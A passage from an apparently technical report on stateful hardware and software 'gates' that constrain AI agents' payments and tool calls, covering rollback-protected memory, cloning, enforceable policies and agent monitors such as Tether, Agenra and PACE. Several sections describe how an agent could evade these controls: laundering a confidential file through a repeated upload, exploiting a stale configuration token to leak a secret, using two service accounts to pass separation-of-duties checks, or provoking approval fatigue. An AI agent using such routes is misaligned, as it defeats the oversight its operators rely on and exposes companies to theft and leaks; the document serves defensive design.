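Here *r*<sub>n</sub> is the latest request. Before calling the device, the host saves record 7 and the request "pay A" on disk. The device computes *S*<sub>8</sub>, stores it, carries out the request and returns the signature with record 8. If the power fails before record 8 reaches the disk, the host supplies record 7 and "pay A" again. The device hashes them together and gets *S*<sub>8</sub>, which matches the value it stored, so it repeats the work and produces the same signature. If an attacker substitutes "pay X", the hash differs and the device refuses. The program must always give the same output for the same input, so Memoir draws its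 random numbers from a seed in the saved record.

Parno and colleagues showed that the protocol is safe with a computer-checked proof of 5,816 steps. The proof assumes the attacker controls the host's disk, software and power, but cannot open the chip. Such an attacker can still stop the program from running, for instance by deleting its record.

The hardware was the weak part because its permanent memory was slow and wore out. On three TPMs, a write to that memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds, and makers expected the memory to survive about 100,000 writes. A company that pays 100 invoices a day and changes the record three times for each would reach that limit in about eleven months. An agent that made 200 controlled calls a minute would reach it in just over eight hours. The TPMs' own counters took 30 to 68 milliseconds to advance, but two of the three chips allowed only one increment every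 3.6 or 4.1 seconds. These were version 1.2 chips, so a buyer should measure a current one before relying on the figures.

Memoir's basic version wrote to this memory for every request and added 76 milliseconds, 43 of them for saving the request to disk. A second version wrote to it only twice per restart, and Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would then last more than 136 years. Between restarts, this version kept the summary in a register that the TPM can update quickly but that returns to zero when the power goes off. A routine had to copy the register into permanent memory before every shutdown. An attacker could prevent this by cutting the power, so a bit in permanent memory recorded that the register was in use, and the program refused to run if that bit was set and the register was zero. An ordinary power cut would therefore leave the gate unable to run unless it had a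 backup power supply. Parno and colleagues built this version, but not the firmware that would trigger the routine automatically.

Many phones and embedded computers have another option, a *Replay Protected Memory Block*, a small section of the flash storage chip. The flash controller and the main processor share a secret key, installed once. Every write must carry a code computed with that key over the data and the current value of a write counter. The controller accepts the write only if both the code and the counter value are correct, and then advances the counter, so a recorded write fails if someone replays it. For a read, the processor sends a random number that the controller must include in its authenticated reply, so nobody can substitute an old reply. But anyone who can use the key can write old data back as a new entry with a valid count, so the block protects a gate only if the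 agent's host cannot use the key.

### Counters on other machines

Intel's SGX processor feature runs a program in an *enclave*, an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. SGX encrypts an enclave's saved state but does not check that it is the latest version, so Intel offered a separate counter service. Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment, and the counter's memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. It would last a few days at one increment every 250 milliseconds, or two years at one a minute. They also found that reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard's battery deleted every counter. A gate that treated a missing counter as zero would then start again with an empty memory.

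ROTE, their alternative, keeps the counters on other computers. When an enclave changes its record, it sends the new count to enclaves on several machines and waits for enough of them to confirm. After a restart, it asks them for the latest count and refuses an older record. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines, so four are enough for one of each. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds when the machines were far apart.

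| Mechanism | Delay per update | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPM permanent memory (2011) | 34–82 ms | About 100,000 writes |
| TPM counter (2011) | 30–68 ms | One increment every 3.6–4.1 s on two of three chips |
| Memoir, basic version | 76 ms added per request | One TPM write per request |
| Memoir, second version | 59 ms added per request | Needs a backup power supply |
| SGX counter (2017) | 80–250 ms | About 1.05 million writes |
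| ROTE on a local network | 1–2 ms | Needs several machines |

According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to break ROTE's guarantee is to reset all the participating machines to their initial state. How hard that is depends on who administers them. If one account controls all four machines, an agent that gains access to it can reset them all. A company that uses ROTE for a gate should put the machines under separate administrators, and preferably in separate buildings, although this makes ROTE somewhat slower.

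Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop processors but kept it in its server processors. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud. A company that runs its gate in a rented enclave therefore has to use other machines or a trusted outside service to detect rollback.

### Two gates with the same memory

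If the gate checks the counter only at start-up, somebody can still run two copies of the gate at once. Both copies read record 7, find the counter at 7 and load the record into working memory, and then each signs A. SGX allows this because the key for an enclave's saved state depends only on the processor and on the program or its developer, so two copies of one program on one machine can read the same file. Intel provides no way to tell the copies apart.

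The gate can prevent two copies of itself from both signing by incrementing the counter before every signature. If both copies last recorded the counter at 7, the first raises it to 8 and can sign. When the second increments the counter, it gets 9 instead of 8, which shows that something else has used the counter, so it must stop before it signs.

Briongos and colleagues examined the designs of 72 published SGX applications and found that cloning worked against 14, including a key management service and 9 of the 14 databases in the sample. Three of the vulnerable applications already used a monotonic counter and were safe from rollback, but could still be cloned. Proof of Luck, which was not in the vulnerable group, reserves every counter on the machine when it starts. This prevents a second copy from starting, but also blocks any other program that needs a counter. The researchers' own tool,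 CloneBuster, looks for signs of a second copy in the processor's cache. It scored up to 0.99 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed clones, where 1 is perfect. That is impressive for a method that needs no special hardware, but a gate for large payments should not rely on a statistical detector when it could use a counter.

A separate device with its own processor avoids this problem because the host cannot start a second copy of it. The owner can still duplicate it by copying the key to a spare device.

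### Backing up a key that must not sign twice

Companies usually copy important keys in case a device breaks. With a stateful gate, two devices with the same key but separate records will each sign A once. NIST has strict rules for a related problem in a family of signature schemes where a copied state does even more damage.

A *stateful hash-based signature* scheme uses a large collection of one-time keys, and the signer records which one comes next. In simplified terms, each key has several chains, each made by hashing a secret number 15 times, and the final value of each chain is part of the public key. To sign the digit 6, the signer publishes the value after 6 hashes, and anyone can check it by hashing 9 more times. Someone who has this value can also compute the value for 7 or 8, but not for 5. The scheme therefore also signs a checksum that gets smaller as the message's digits get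 larger, so raising a digit would require going backwards in a checksum chain. If the signer uses the same key for a second message, an attacker can take the earlier value from each chain, including the checksum chains, and combine them into a signature on a message that nobody approved.

Rolling back an ordinary gate makes old payments available again. If the gate uses one of these schemes, a rollback can let an attacker sign new ones. Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, which is NIST's Special Publication 800-208, therefore set these requirements:

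- The signer must be a hardware device with at least Level 3 physical security on the US government's scale, and its software must be fixed or tightly limited.
- The device must have no mode that bypasses the rules.
- Private key material must never leave the device, even in encrypted form.
- The device must advance the index of the next key, and save it in permanent memory, before it releases the signature or accepts another request.

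This is the counter-first order, but it does not risk lockout, because the index is the whole state and no outside record can fall behind it. A power failure after the save wastes one key out of thousands or more. Cooper and colleagues warn that the save must be a completed write. Many operating systems hold a write in temporary memory for a while, and if the device releases the signature before the write is complete and then loses power, it will use the same key again.

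The ban on export rules out ordinary backups. Cooper and colleagues suggest dividing the keys between devices instead. In their example, an organisation needs at most 10,000 signatures and creates 20 groups of keys, 10 on each of two devices. One top-level key signs all the groups at the start, after which the organisation no longer needs it. The devices never share keys, and if one fails, the other still has enough. A company could divide a payment gate in the same way, with one device for each set of suppliers. However, another device could not take over a failed device's suppliers without its record.

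Users found the ban on export difficult to work with. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced that NIST would revise the document to allow export while limiting the risks. The revision was in progress according to NIST's page *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, last updated in April 2025. In December 2025, Hamilton Silberg of NIST replied to Wheeler's *Status of XMSS Test Vectors and support for BC/DR* (2025), outlined a method for safely moving portions of the key state between devices, and hoped to publish a white paper in early 2026. NIST was still revising SP 800-208 in April 2026, according to ICMC's notice for a conference talk, *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026).

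The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has been working on its own guidance. The draft *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026) separates *export*, which copies the key and state to storage, from *transfer*, which moves ownership from one device to another. The reviewer Deb Cooley supported the work and called NIST's document "woefully lacking" on backup and transfer, according to the draft's review record (IETF, *Hash-based Signatures*, 2026). Memoir already had a form of transfer for software upgrades. In one indivisible step, the old program encrypts its record for the new one and enters a final state in which it refuses every request. A company that replaces its gate needs the same procedure, because it would have two gates if the old device kept working.

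Wiggers advises most applications to use post-quantum signatures that need no such state. This is good advice for a payment gate too, since it removes the danger of forgery, but the gate still has to keep a record that it signed A.

### Memory that is safe to lose

The effect of losing memory depends on what the memory holds. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit controls an essential function and has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A signed licence raises the allowance, every operation lowers it, and at zero the circuit stops working. Someone who cuts the power to reset the memory loses whatever allowance was left.

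Petrie's design, which has not yet been built, is a circuit that stores permissions and blocks an action when its permission is missing. An old licence cannot restore a missing permission, because the circuit generates a random 128-bit number for each request and a licence is valid only for the number generated for its own request.

Each entry in a list of used approvals forbids the reuse of one approval, so the gate signs if the entry is missing. Under the version rule, a gate with an empty record would treat every debt as new and accept A as version 1, even if the bank had already paid B. Tendermint KMS makes this mistake when its file is missing. A gate should create its memory once, under supervision, and afterwards treat missing memory as a fault.

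A payment gate could use Petrie's method for part of its work. The gate would generate a random number for each approval, the manager would sign it together with the payment, and the gate would keep the number in working memory until it signed the payment itself. A power cut would erase the numbers, so A and every other outstanding approval would be void, and the manager would have to approve those payments again. This protects against old approvals, but the gate would also forget which invoices the company had paid, so it could not catch a new approval for one of them. The record of paid invoices therefore has to survive a power cut.

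Petrie also describes a variant that needs no random numbers. It counts licences with antifuses, tiny links that a circuit can change once and never restore. About 2,000 of them would cover a licence a day for five years. Nobody can wind this counter back by copying files, but changing a link requires a high voltage from outside the circuit, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that supply. A gate that used antifuses should therefore check that the link has changed before it signs. Two thousand links would be too few for most companies' payments but enough for rare events such as cancelling a stolen approval key.

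### Where agent gates keep their records

Several published agent gates protect a key with hardware, but none described here is known to keep its list of used and replaced approvals in hardware too. The device protects keys in Sambrook and Sovio's prototype, the Agent Authenticator, Ledger's Agent Intent and the YubiKey schemes, but it has no documented record of used approvals. CapLease, Server Ledger and CommitGate keep such records entirely in software. A supplier may have built a gate that keeps both the key and the records in hardware without publishing the details.

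Two designs come close to keeping a gate's record of past approvals in hardware. Ledger's product for companies keeps the approval policy in hardware, but its documentation describes no record of past approvals. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that a group of affected people decide whether an agent may run and how much computing it may use. A signed licence would state the budget, and a controller on the AI chip would measure the agent's use and stop it when the budget ran out. The controller would count computation or tool calls, so its count could not show whether the company had already paid an invoice. This proposal has not been built.

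Until suppliers publish more, a buyer can test a gate directly. The buyer approves a small payment, backs up the host, lets the gate sign, restores the backup and requests the same payment again. A gate whose memory is protected will either refuse the request or return the original signature with the same idempotency key. If the gate produces a new signature with a new key, anyone who can restore the host can make the company pay twice.

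## Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate with protected memory can base its decisions on everything that has happened so far, but not on what will happen next. With a few bytes of memory, it can enforce a rule that it never signs a payment that a later approval has replaced. It can't enforce a rule that the company using it eventually pays every valid refund, however much memory it has.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), explains why. Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule, and proves that they can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule *P* is a safety property if

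for every run that breaks *P*, there is a number *i* such that every possible continuation of the run's first *i* steps also breaks *P*.

In other words, every violation happens at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it. The monitor needs such a point because it can base its decision only on the steps so far. It can't allow a bad start on the assumption that later steps will make up for it, and it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps or it never rejects it at all.

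The first rule fits the definition because once the gate signs A after accepting B, no later step can undo the violation. The refund rule does not fit. However long a customer has waited, the company may still send the money later, so the record never proves that the company has broken the rule. Refusing an action wouldn't help either, because a refusal does not send anyone money. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

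*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same limit for agents' tool calls, using the example rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A gate that must decide on each payment as it comes may allow one that is never confirmed or block one that would have been. A more powerful mechanism could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not make any more rules enforceable.

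### An automaton for superseded approvals

Schneider describes enforceable rules with a *security automaton*, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and the moves that each event allows. If the automaton has no move for the next event, the monitor stops the program. A gate can simply refuse the request and stay in the same state. For approval A, two states are enough:

```
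                      B arrives
 [ A is current ]  --------------->  [ A is superseded ]

 permits "sign A"                    permits everything
 and everything else                 except "sign A"
```

The general version has one state for each possible value of *n*, the highest version number that the gate has accepted for a debt:

approve(*v*): *n* becomes the larger of *n* and *v*

sign(*v*): *n* stays the same if *v* = *n*; otherwise there is no move

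This is the version rule for debts without its status field, which adds the signed and paid states. A company can write its other rules as separate automata instead of one rule that covers everything. The automata run side by side, and the gate signs only if every one of them has a move.

A rule must define its events as carefully as its states. Schneider's first example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, works only if "send" covers every way the program can send anything. Similarly, "sign A" must cover every wording of the same payment, and all of them must reach the gate.

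### Events that a gate can only observe

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than three days for a refund" is a safety property because the company breaks it at a definite moment, when the three days run out. A monitor cannot prevent that violation by blocking an action, because the passage of time triggers it.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) builds a general theory on this difference. It divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, and shows that every violation of an enforceable rule must occur at a preventable event. The paper compares two rules with the same time limit. One says that nobody may log in for three time units after a failed login. A monitor can enforce this by watching the failures and the clock and blocking logins in the meantime. The other requires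 a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this because it can observe the deadline passing but can't prevent it.

A payment gate observes the manager's approvals and withdrawals, the bank's receipts and the time, but it can prevent only its own signatures. It can therefore enforce "the gate never signs A after B has reached it", but not "the bank never pays A after the manager approves B". The bank could still pay A on an earlier signature, though the expiry time in the signature limits how long it can do so.

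### How much the gate has to remember

Suppose a gate controls 10,000 objects, such as software packages, and stores an eight-byte version number for each. That takes 10,000 × 8 = 80,000 bytes, however often the approvals change. The gate could instead store a 32-byte hash of every superseded approval, but that list would grow by 32 bytes each time an approval was superseded.

| Replacements per object | Version numbers | List of superseded approvals |
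|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 bytes | 320,000 bytes |
| 10 | 80,000 bytes | 3.2 million bytes |
| 100 | 80,000 bytes | 32 million bytes |

The gate must also match each version number to its object. If it identifies each object by a 32-byte hash, the table grows to 400,000 bytes, about 300 times the minimum permanent memory in the 2011 TPM specification. A small chip would therefore store only the root of the table's hash tree.

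The table grows with the number of objects. Every invoice is a new object, so a company that receives 100 a day adds 36,500 entries a year. It can't just delete the entries for paid invoices, because the gate would treat an invoice with no entry as a new debt. If the approval service signs the invoice date, the gate could instead store a cut-off date and refuse every invoice issued before it. Someone would then have to handle any older unpaid invoices by hand.

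A single number per object also loses information when a new approval does not cancel all earlier ones. If approvals 4 and 5 are alternatives and a manager withdraws 5, a gate that stores only "5" will wrongly refuse 4. An auditor also cannot tell from the number whether the company used approval 3, withdrew it or never issued it.

Other rules need more memory because they depend on the order of events. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studies monitors that remember which events have happened but not in what order. Suppose a rule permits four events only in the orders *a, b, c, d* and *b, a, d, c*. After two events, the monitor's record is {*a*, *b*} in both cases. If the monitor permits *c* after *a, b*, it must also permit *c* after *b, a*, which the rule forbids.

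An unordered set is still enough for many practical rules. Fong's examples include the Chinese Wall rule, under which a consultant who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. The rule against superseded approvals is equally simple, because the gate has to check only whether a later approval has arrived, and the highest version number in the set is enough for that. However, a set does not count repetitions, so two payments of 100 dollars to the same supplier leave the same set as one, unless each payment has its own number.

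### Limits, separate duties and leaks

A daily limit therefore needs a counter. Ray describes one for each recipient and day, with a trusted clock to supply the date. If *s* is the amount already sent to a recipient that day, *x* the new payment and *c* the limit, the gate signs only if

*s* + *x* ≤ *c*.

With a daily limit of 1,000 dollars per recipient, a gate will sign two payments of 400 dollars to the same recipient and refuse a third of 300. An agent can still send 1,000 dollars just before midnight and another 1,000 just after, or divide the money among several recipients, so a company probably wants an overall limit as well. Counters that only go up make rules easier to check in advance. Ray proves that a program can analyse a useful class of such rules, whereas with two counters that can also go down, some basic questions about a policy are undecidable.

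*Separation of duties* means that no single person can complete a sensitive task alone. For example, the person who enters a supplier's new bank account is not allowed to approve the first payment to it. The gate records which key signed the account change and refuses an approval signed with the same key. But the gate can only compare keys, so a manager with two keys can pass the check alone, and so can an agent that controls two service accounts.

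A harder case is a document that leaves the company through steps that each look harmless. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, overwrites the report file with a confidential inventory, and uploads the file again. The first and third commands are identical, so a gate without memory must allow both or refuse both.

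Tether, a software monitor from Google DeepMind, attaches a label such as "public" or "sensitive" to each file. When the agent copies the inventory into the report, Tether labels the report sensitive and refuses the second upload. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate copies. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits all of them.

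Strictly speaking, "no secret information gets out" is not a safety property. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the agent would have sent a different message if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that happened. Schneider notes that monitors enforce a stricter rule instead. Tether does this by treating any script that reads one file and then writes another as though the contents may have moved between them, so it sometimes refuses harmless work.

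In two tests with coding agents, Tether refused few harmless runs, 2.3 per cent in one and 5.0 per cent in the other, and stopped every attack that it could trace. That result excludes attacks through systems it does not trace, such as databases and background programs, and attacks that break no rule about data flow. A separate signing device would be at a disadvantage because it cannot track file copying itself and would have to trust software on the agent's host to report the labels.

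In a pilot of 24 runs, one developer tried to measure how much this kind of memory helps. An agent used mock email, server, code-hosting and payment services in four attack scenarios and four similar but legitimate ones. The developer ran each of the eight under three policies.

| Policy | Attacks that reached the forbidden result | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward every request | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
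| Check each request alone | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Check the state that would result | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the fourth attack under the second policy, the model gave up on its own. The policy that checked each request alone therefore blocked nothing, and the developer does not count that run as a security success. The pilot used a single low-cost model, and the developer also designed the tasks. The developer notes that four fixed attacks cannot establish a success rate of zero, and that a harder test would include attackers who adapt after a refusal. The pilot shows that the mechanism can work on the kind of case it was built for, but gives little indication of how often it would fail elsewhere.

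### Agenra: permissions that run out

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, published in August, present a language for writing such rules and a software monitor that enforces them. In their main example, an agent must send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. The policy sets several conditions:

- The text carries the label "public" and comes from the tool that removes the confidential fields.
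- The recipient is the address that the company's directory returned for Alice.
- The user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application both have a use left.
- If the company requires approval, an unused approval exists for this exact call.

The monitor deducts the use before the mail tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. A lost reply from the tool therefore cannot lead to a second message, but a failed first attempt uses up the task's only send.

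When permissions can be used up, widening one can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. An administrator then widens the permission for B, which is listed first, to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

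A better method of choosing permissions would not always help, because the monitor has to choose before it knows which request will come next. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent asks for A. If the monitor uses up the first permission, it can't allow B later, and if it uses up the second, it can't allow C. A company can avoid the problem by giving each object its own permission, but it then loses the convenience of a shared allowance.

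Agenra can check whether a change to a policy would break existing tasks. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes, and the checks certified all 21 that preserved every task and none of the 30 that did not. This is a good result for changes the researchers wrote themselves, but the checks cover only whether old tasks still work. Raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two passes, even though the agent can then send the report twice if someone approves it again.

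Agenra's decision-making code is written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to prove, among other things, that the deployed code checks the origin of each argument correctly and that a certified change preserves existing tasks. They assumed that calls run one at a time and that every relevant action passes through the monitor. They also trusted the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools, the descriptions of what each tool does, the tool that removes confidential fields, and the people who approve requests.

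Two of the tests show how much depends on these assumptions. In one, someone had registered only some of the effects of a tool that deletes several files, so the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. In the other, the policy required the message to come from the tool that removes confidential fields but did not restrict that tool's input, so an attacker's text could pass through it and reach Alice. An extra rule about the input fixed this, but a person had to notice that the rule was missing.

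### PACE: an unchanged number and a leaked secret

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines two checks just before each tool call. The first compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised, including the resource, the arguments, the budget and the expiry time. The second uses a graph of where data has come from and where it may go. If a path leads from secret or untrusted data to a dangerous effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut it. Usually this means blocking the call, because removing one suspect argument is safe only if the model would have made the same call without it.

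For each decision, a separate program recomputes whether the cut separates the data from the effect and whether the effect is authorised. Li and colleagues prove on paper that a covered path cannot be completed if this program accepts the decision, the tool descriptions are accurate and the cut takes effect. The program relies on the same descriptions as the rest of PACE, so both miss anything the descriptions omit. PACE recognises a secret in common encodings such as base64, but may miss one the model has paraphrased, translated or divided into short fragments.

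The proofs cover the certified version, which always keeps the cut. Li and colleagues tested a different version, which can restore a blocked call if its effects are authorised. This makes it more useful but gives up the guarantee about paths. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, it reduced the worst attack success rate from 48–100 per cent to 0–8 per cent, depending on the model. In a smaller test, none of 30 attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against an unprotected agent.

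Comparing the parts shows why they relaxed the certified version. With the path check alone, no attack on a subset of AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 14 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 77 per cent. The effects check also stopped every attack on that subset, and the agent still completed 65 per cent of its tasks. For most companies, checking the effects against the request is therefore the better place to start.

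PACE gives its configuration a number, which goes up whenever someone changes the rules, the permissions or the descriptions of the tools. Li and colleagues describe how a secret could escape if a token were tied to this number alone:

1. One call asks to send a shared file outside the company. The file is harmless, so PACE authorises the call with a token that carries configuration number 12, say.
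2. Before that call runs, another call writes a secret into the file.
3. Nobody has changed the configuration, so its number is still 12 and the token is still valid. The first call sends the secret.

PACE therefore uses a second number that goes up when the data or its labels change, and cancels a call if either number changes before the call runs. The prototype makes this check only within a single process. For a system spread over several machines, Li and colleagues specify a lock that makes other calls wait until the first finishes, but they did not test it.

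A payment gate can fail in the same way if an approval refers only to "the account on file", because its version number does not change when someone edits the address book.

### Consequences outside the request

All these rules work on facts that someone has put into a form the gate can read. If a supplier never delivered the goods, the gate still signs the payment as long as the invoice number, account, amount and approval are correct and the payment is within the daily limit. A software release can also match the approved hash and still contain a back door that the reviewer missed. Sistla and colleagues excluded such attacks from their tests because the harm lies in what the action means, and they argue that no formal rule can prevent these attacks without also blocking useful work.

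A company can ask a language model to judge meaning, such as whether an email contains personal information. Ray treats such a judge as fallible and shows that, with fixed information, it can reduce missed violations only so far without blocking more legitimate actions. Guaranteeing few misses may even require blocking everything. Past records also do not reliably predict how the judge will perform, because an agent that meets a refusal may try something it would never have tried otherwise.

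Sometimes the company can turn the missing fact into a field the gate can check. For example, it could require a signed delivery note for each invoice, and the gate would block payment without one. This rule is an ordinary safety property and needs little memory, but the gate would then depend on the warehouse worker who signs the note.

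## What refusal costs, and how a locked gate is recovered

If the warehouse worker is ill, nobody signs the delivery note, and the gate refuses to pay for goods that have arrived. The gate is failing closed, as it should, but the supplier is still unpaid and may hold back the next delivery. The check itself takes little time, since CapLease's ledger took under a millisecond. The main harm comes from refusing legitimate requests and from the time people then spend sorting them out.

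Let *q* be the chance that a request is illegitimate, *L* the loss from allowing a bad one and *D* the loss from delaying a good one. On average, refusing costs less than allowing when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*.

For a 500-dollar payment with a late fee of 10 dollars, refusal is the better choice once *q* exceeds 10/510, or about 2 per cent. Refusal can be much harder to justify when the action corrects an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent has released software that overcharges customers, and the company will lose 20,000 dollars before it can reach a manager. Rolling back to the previous release by mistake would cost 2,000 dollars. Refusing the rollback is then the better choice only if *q* exceeds 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent. The gate cannot estimate *q* for a single request, and an attacker would label every request a correction, so the owner has to decide in advance which actions to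 treat differently.

Emergency stops are easier to handle because a message that revokes an approval or suspends all payments can only reduce what the gate will sign. The gate can accept one from any of several people, even while it is locked, and the bank should accept one directly in case the gate has failed. Someone could misuse a stop to halt the company's payments, but they would not receive any money, and the company could resume payments later. A stop that itself does damage, such as switching off servers that a hospital depends on, needs approval like any other consequential action.

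A correction is itself an action with effects, so the gate can't allow it without approval. But a manager who approves a software release can approve a rollback at the same time, for instance one return to the previous version within 48 hours. The agent can then roll back the release at night without having to reach the manager, and the most it can do with this permission is restore software that the company was already running.

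### When a node and its signer disagree

Issue 9213 in Core Lightning's public tracker describes a correct refusal that leaves a payment channel stuck. Suppose the node builds state 8 with a payment of 100 in it, the Validating Lightning Signer signs it, and the node crashes before saving its own copy. After restarting, the node has no record of the payment, so it builds a different state 8 and requests a signature. The signer will accept only the first version, which the node can no longer reproduce. The owner can close the channel on the blockchain, but that costs a fee and ties up the money for a while.

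The issue rejects the obvious remedy, letting the signer accept another version of its latest state, because the other party to the channel may control the node. That fear is reasonable in a network where strangers open channels with each other. *Towards A K-of-N Lightning Network Node* argues that nobody is better placed to steal from a channel than the other party to it.

The theft could go like this:

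1. The thief sends 100 into the owner's node through one channel, for the node to forward through a second channel to another node that the thief controls.
2. State 8 of the second channel includes the 100, and the signer signs it.
3. The hijacked node pretends to have crashed and asks for a state 8 without the payment.
4. If the signer agrees, its record now shows that the 100 never left, so it allows a refund in the first channel.
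5. The thief publishes the original state 8, which is still valid, and collects the 100 as well.

An honest node that has crashed and a hijacked node that pretends to have crashed can send the same request *r* to a signer with the same stored state *s*. The signer's decision *f*(*r*, *s*) is then the same for both, so any rule that approves the request for the honest owner also approves it for a thief. To tell them apart, the signer would need information from outside the node.

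Attackers may not have to pretend, either. *Crashing CLN with a flood of pings* (2026) describes a test in which 100 connections sent a Core Lightning node small messages that each required a reply of 65,531 bytes, and never read the replies. The node ran out of memory and the operating system killed it. The developers have since fixed the flaw. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes another denial of service, found with randomly generated messages, that involved what Core Lightning's signing program expects from the other party when a channel opens.

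The strict rule is better for owners of any size, because a stuck channel means a fee and a wait, while the relaxed rule puts the balance at risk. The practical task is to make such disagreements rare. A node that saved each proposed state in full before requesting a signature could repeat the request exactly after a crash, unless a payment in that state had since expired.

Some disagreements come from how the two programs communicate. *CLN / VLS sync problem w/ RevokeCommitmentTx* records one from an automated test in January 2024. The signer had checked state 5 and received a request to revoke state 4, but both programs restarted before it replied. The node then requested a public value that it needed for state 6. The signer treated this as also requesting the revocation of state 4, which its saved number did not yet allow, so it reported a violation.

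The developers dealt with this kind of fault without weakening the rule. *ValidateHolderCommitment needs to be split* calls for separate requests to check the new state and revoke the old one, with the node saving its record in between. *hsmd*, a proposed change to Core Lightning's signing interface, adds a separate command for revocation. A payment gate should also use separate requests, so that checking an approval's status never uses it up.

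### A lock that closes on the first wrong signal

Nuclear weapons contain a much stricter device called a strong link, a mechanical safety switch that keeps energy away from the parts that start a detonation. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the firing system to a vault with two shutters, one electrical and one magnetic, each of which opens only for its own signal. An engineer quoted in the article says the challenge is to provide the required safety "without affecting reliability".

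Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a route through a maze. The signal is a sequence of two types of events, A and B, and steel teeth in the strong link typically encode the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one place, but a single wrong event locks it in the safe position until somebody resets it by hand.

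The sequence needs careful design because accidents do not produce random signals. If a fire generated As and Bs with equal probability, the chance of any particular sequence of 24 would be (1/2)<sup>24</sup>, about one in 17 million. But suppose the correct sequence were 23 As and then a B, and damaged wiring produced an A 23 times out of 24. The chance would be

(23/24)<sup>23</sup> × 1/24 ≈ 0.016,

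or about one in 64. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend equal numbers of As and Bs, and no regular pattern. Extra attempts would give an accident extra chances. The MC2969, a strong link that allows several tries, uses a sequence of 47 events.

A payment gate has much less reason than a strong link to lock after one mistake. Nobody is likely to forge a secure digital signature by luck, even in a million attempts, so locking after the first bad one adds almost no protection. Locking would also let an agent disable the gate with a single bad request. Anyone who can send a strong link a wrong event can lock it too, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, and its correct sequence is usually not secret.

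The strong link has a useful third response, which is to ignore any input it recognises as neither A nor B. A gate could similarly discard garbled requests, refuse a request that relies on a used approval, and lock only when its own record fails the check against its counter.

Some weapons carried by aircraft also have a buffer that holds the signal until release. If the crew abort the mission, a "resafe" message overwrites the buffer before the strong link has received anything. Spray and Cooper warn that if the buffer holds the correct signal, an accident could send it to the strong link. A gate can also make an action easier to call off by signing late. If a payment is due on Friday, the gate should hold the approval until Friday before signing, because cancelling an approval is much easier than recalling a signature.

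The Air Force also needed to check the equipment that generates the signal. According to *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, Sandia developed a separate receiver that responds to a proper signal and rejects an improper one. A gate's maker could similarly offer developers a test device whose signatures no bank accepts, so that they find formatting mistakes before one blocks a real payment.

### Getting a locked gate working again

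Any override should authorise one exact action and add an entry to the gate's record. Switching off the rules is far more dangerous than such an override. The January 2024 log shows that the Lightning signer was running in permissive mode, which also approved all invoices and payments automatically.

| Method | What it can fix | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval | An approval that is no longer valid | The approver, or anyone who deceives the approver |
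| Quorum of key holders | A locked gate, or a rule that blocks a necessary action | Any group large enough to form the quorum, or a thief with that many keys |
| Delayed override | A problem that can wait | Anyone who can start the override while nobody is watching |
| Replacement device | Broken hardware or a lost record | Whoever can register a new key with the bank |

A *fresh approval* is the method that takes the least effort, and it should resolve most refusals. It does not help if the gate's record has failed its own check, because the gate then has no reliable record of which version numbers it has accepted. An agent could also provoke refusals to cause approval fatigue, so the prompt should show how many times the gate has refused the same payment, and why.

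A *quorum* requires, say, three of five people to agree. If each is reachable 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least three are available 99.1 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting each person's key, the chance of getting three or more is about 0.12 per cent. That last figure is optimistic, because people who work in the same office and read the same screen can be fooled together.

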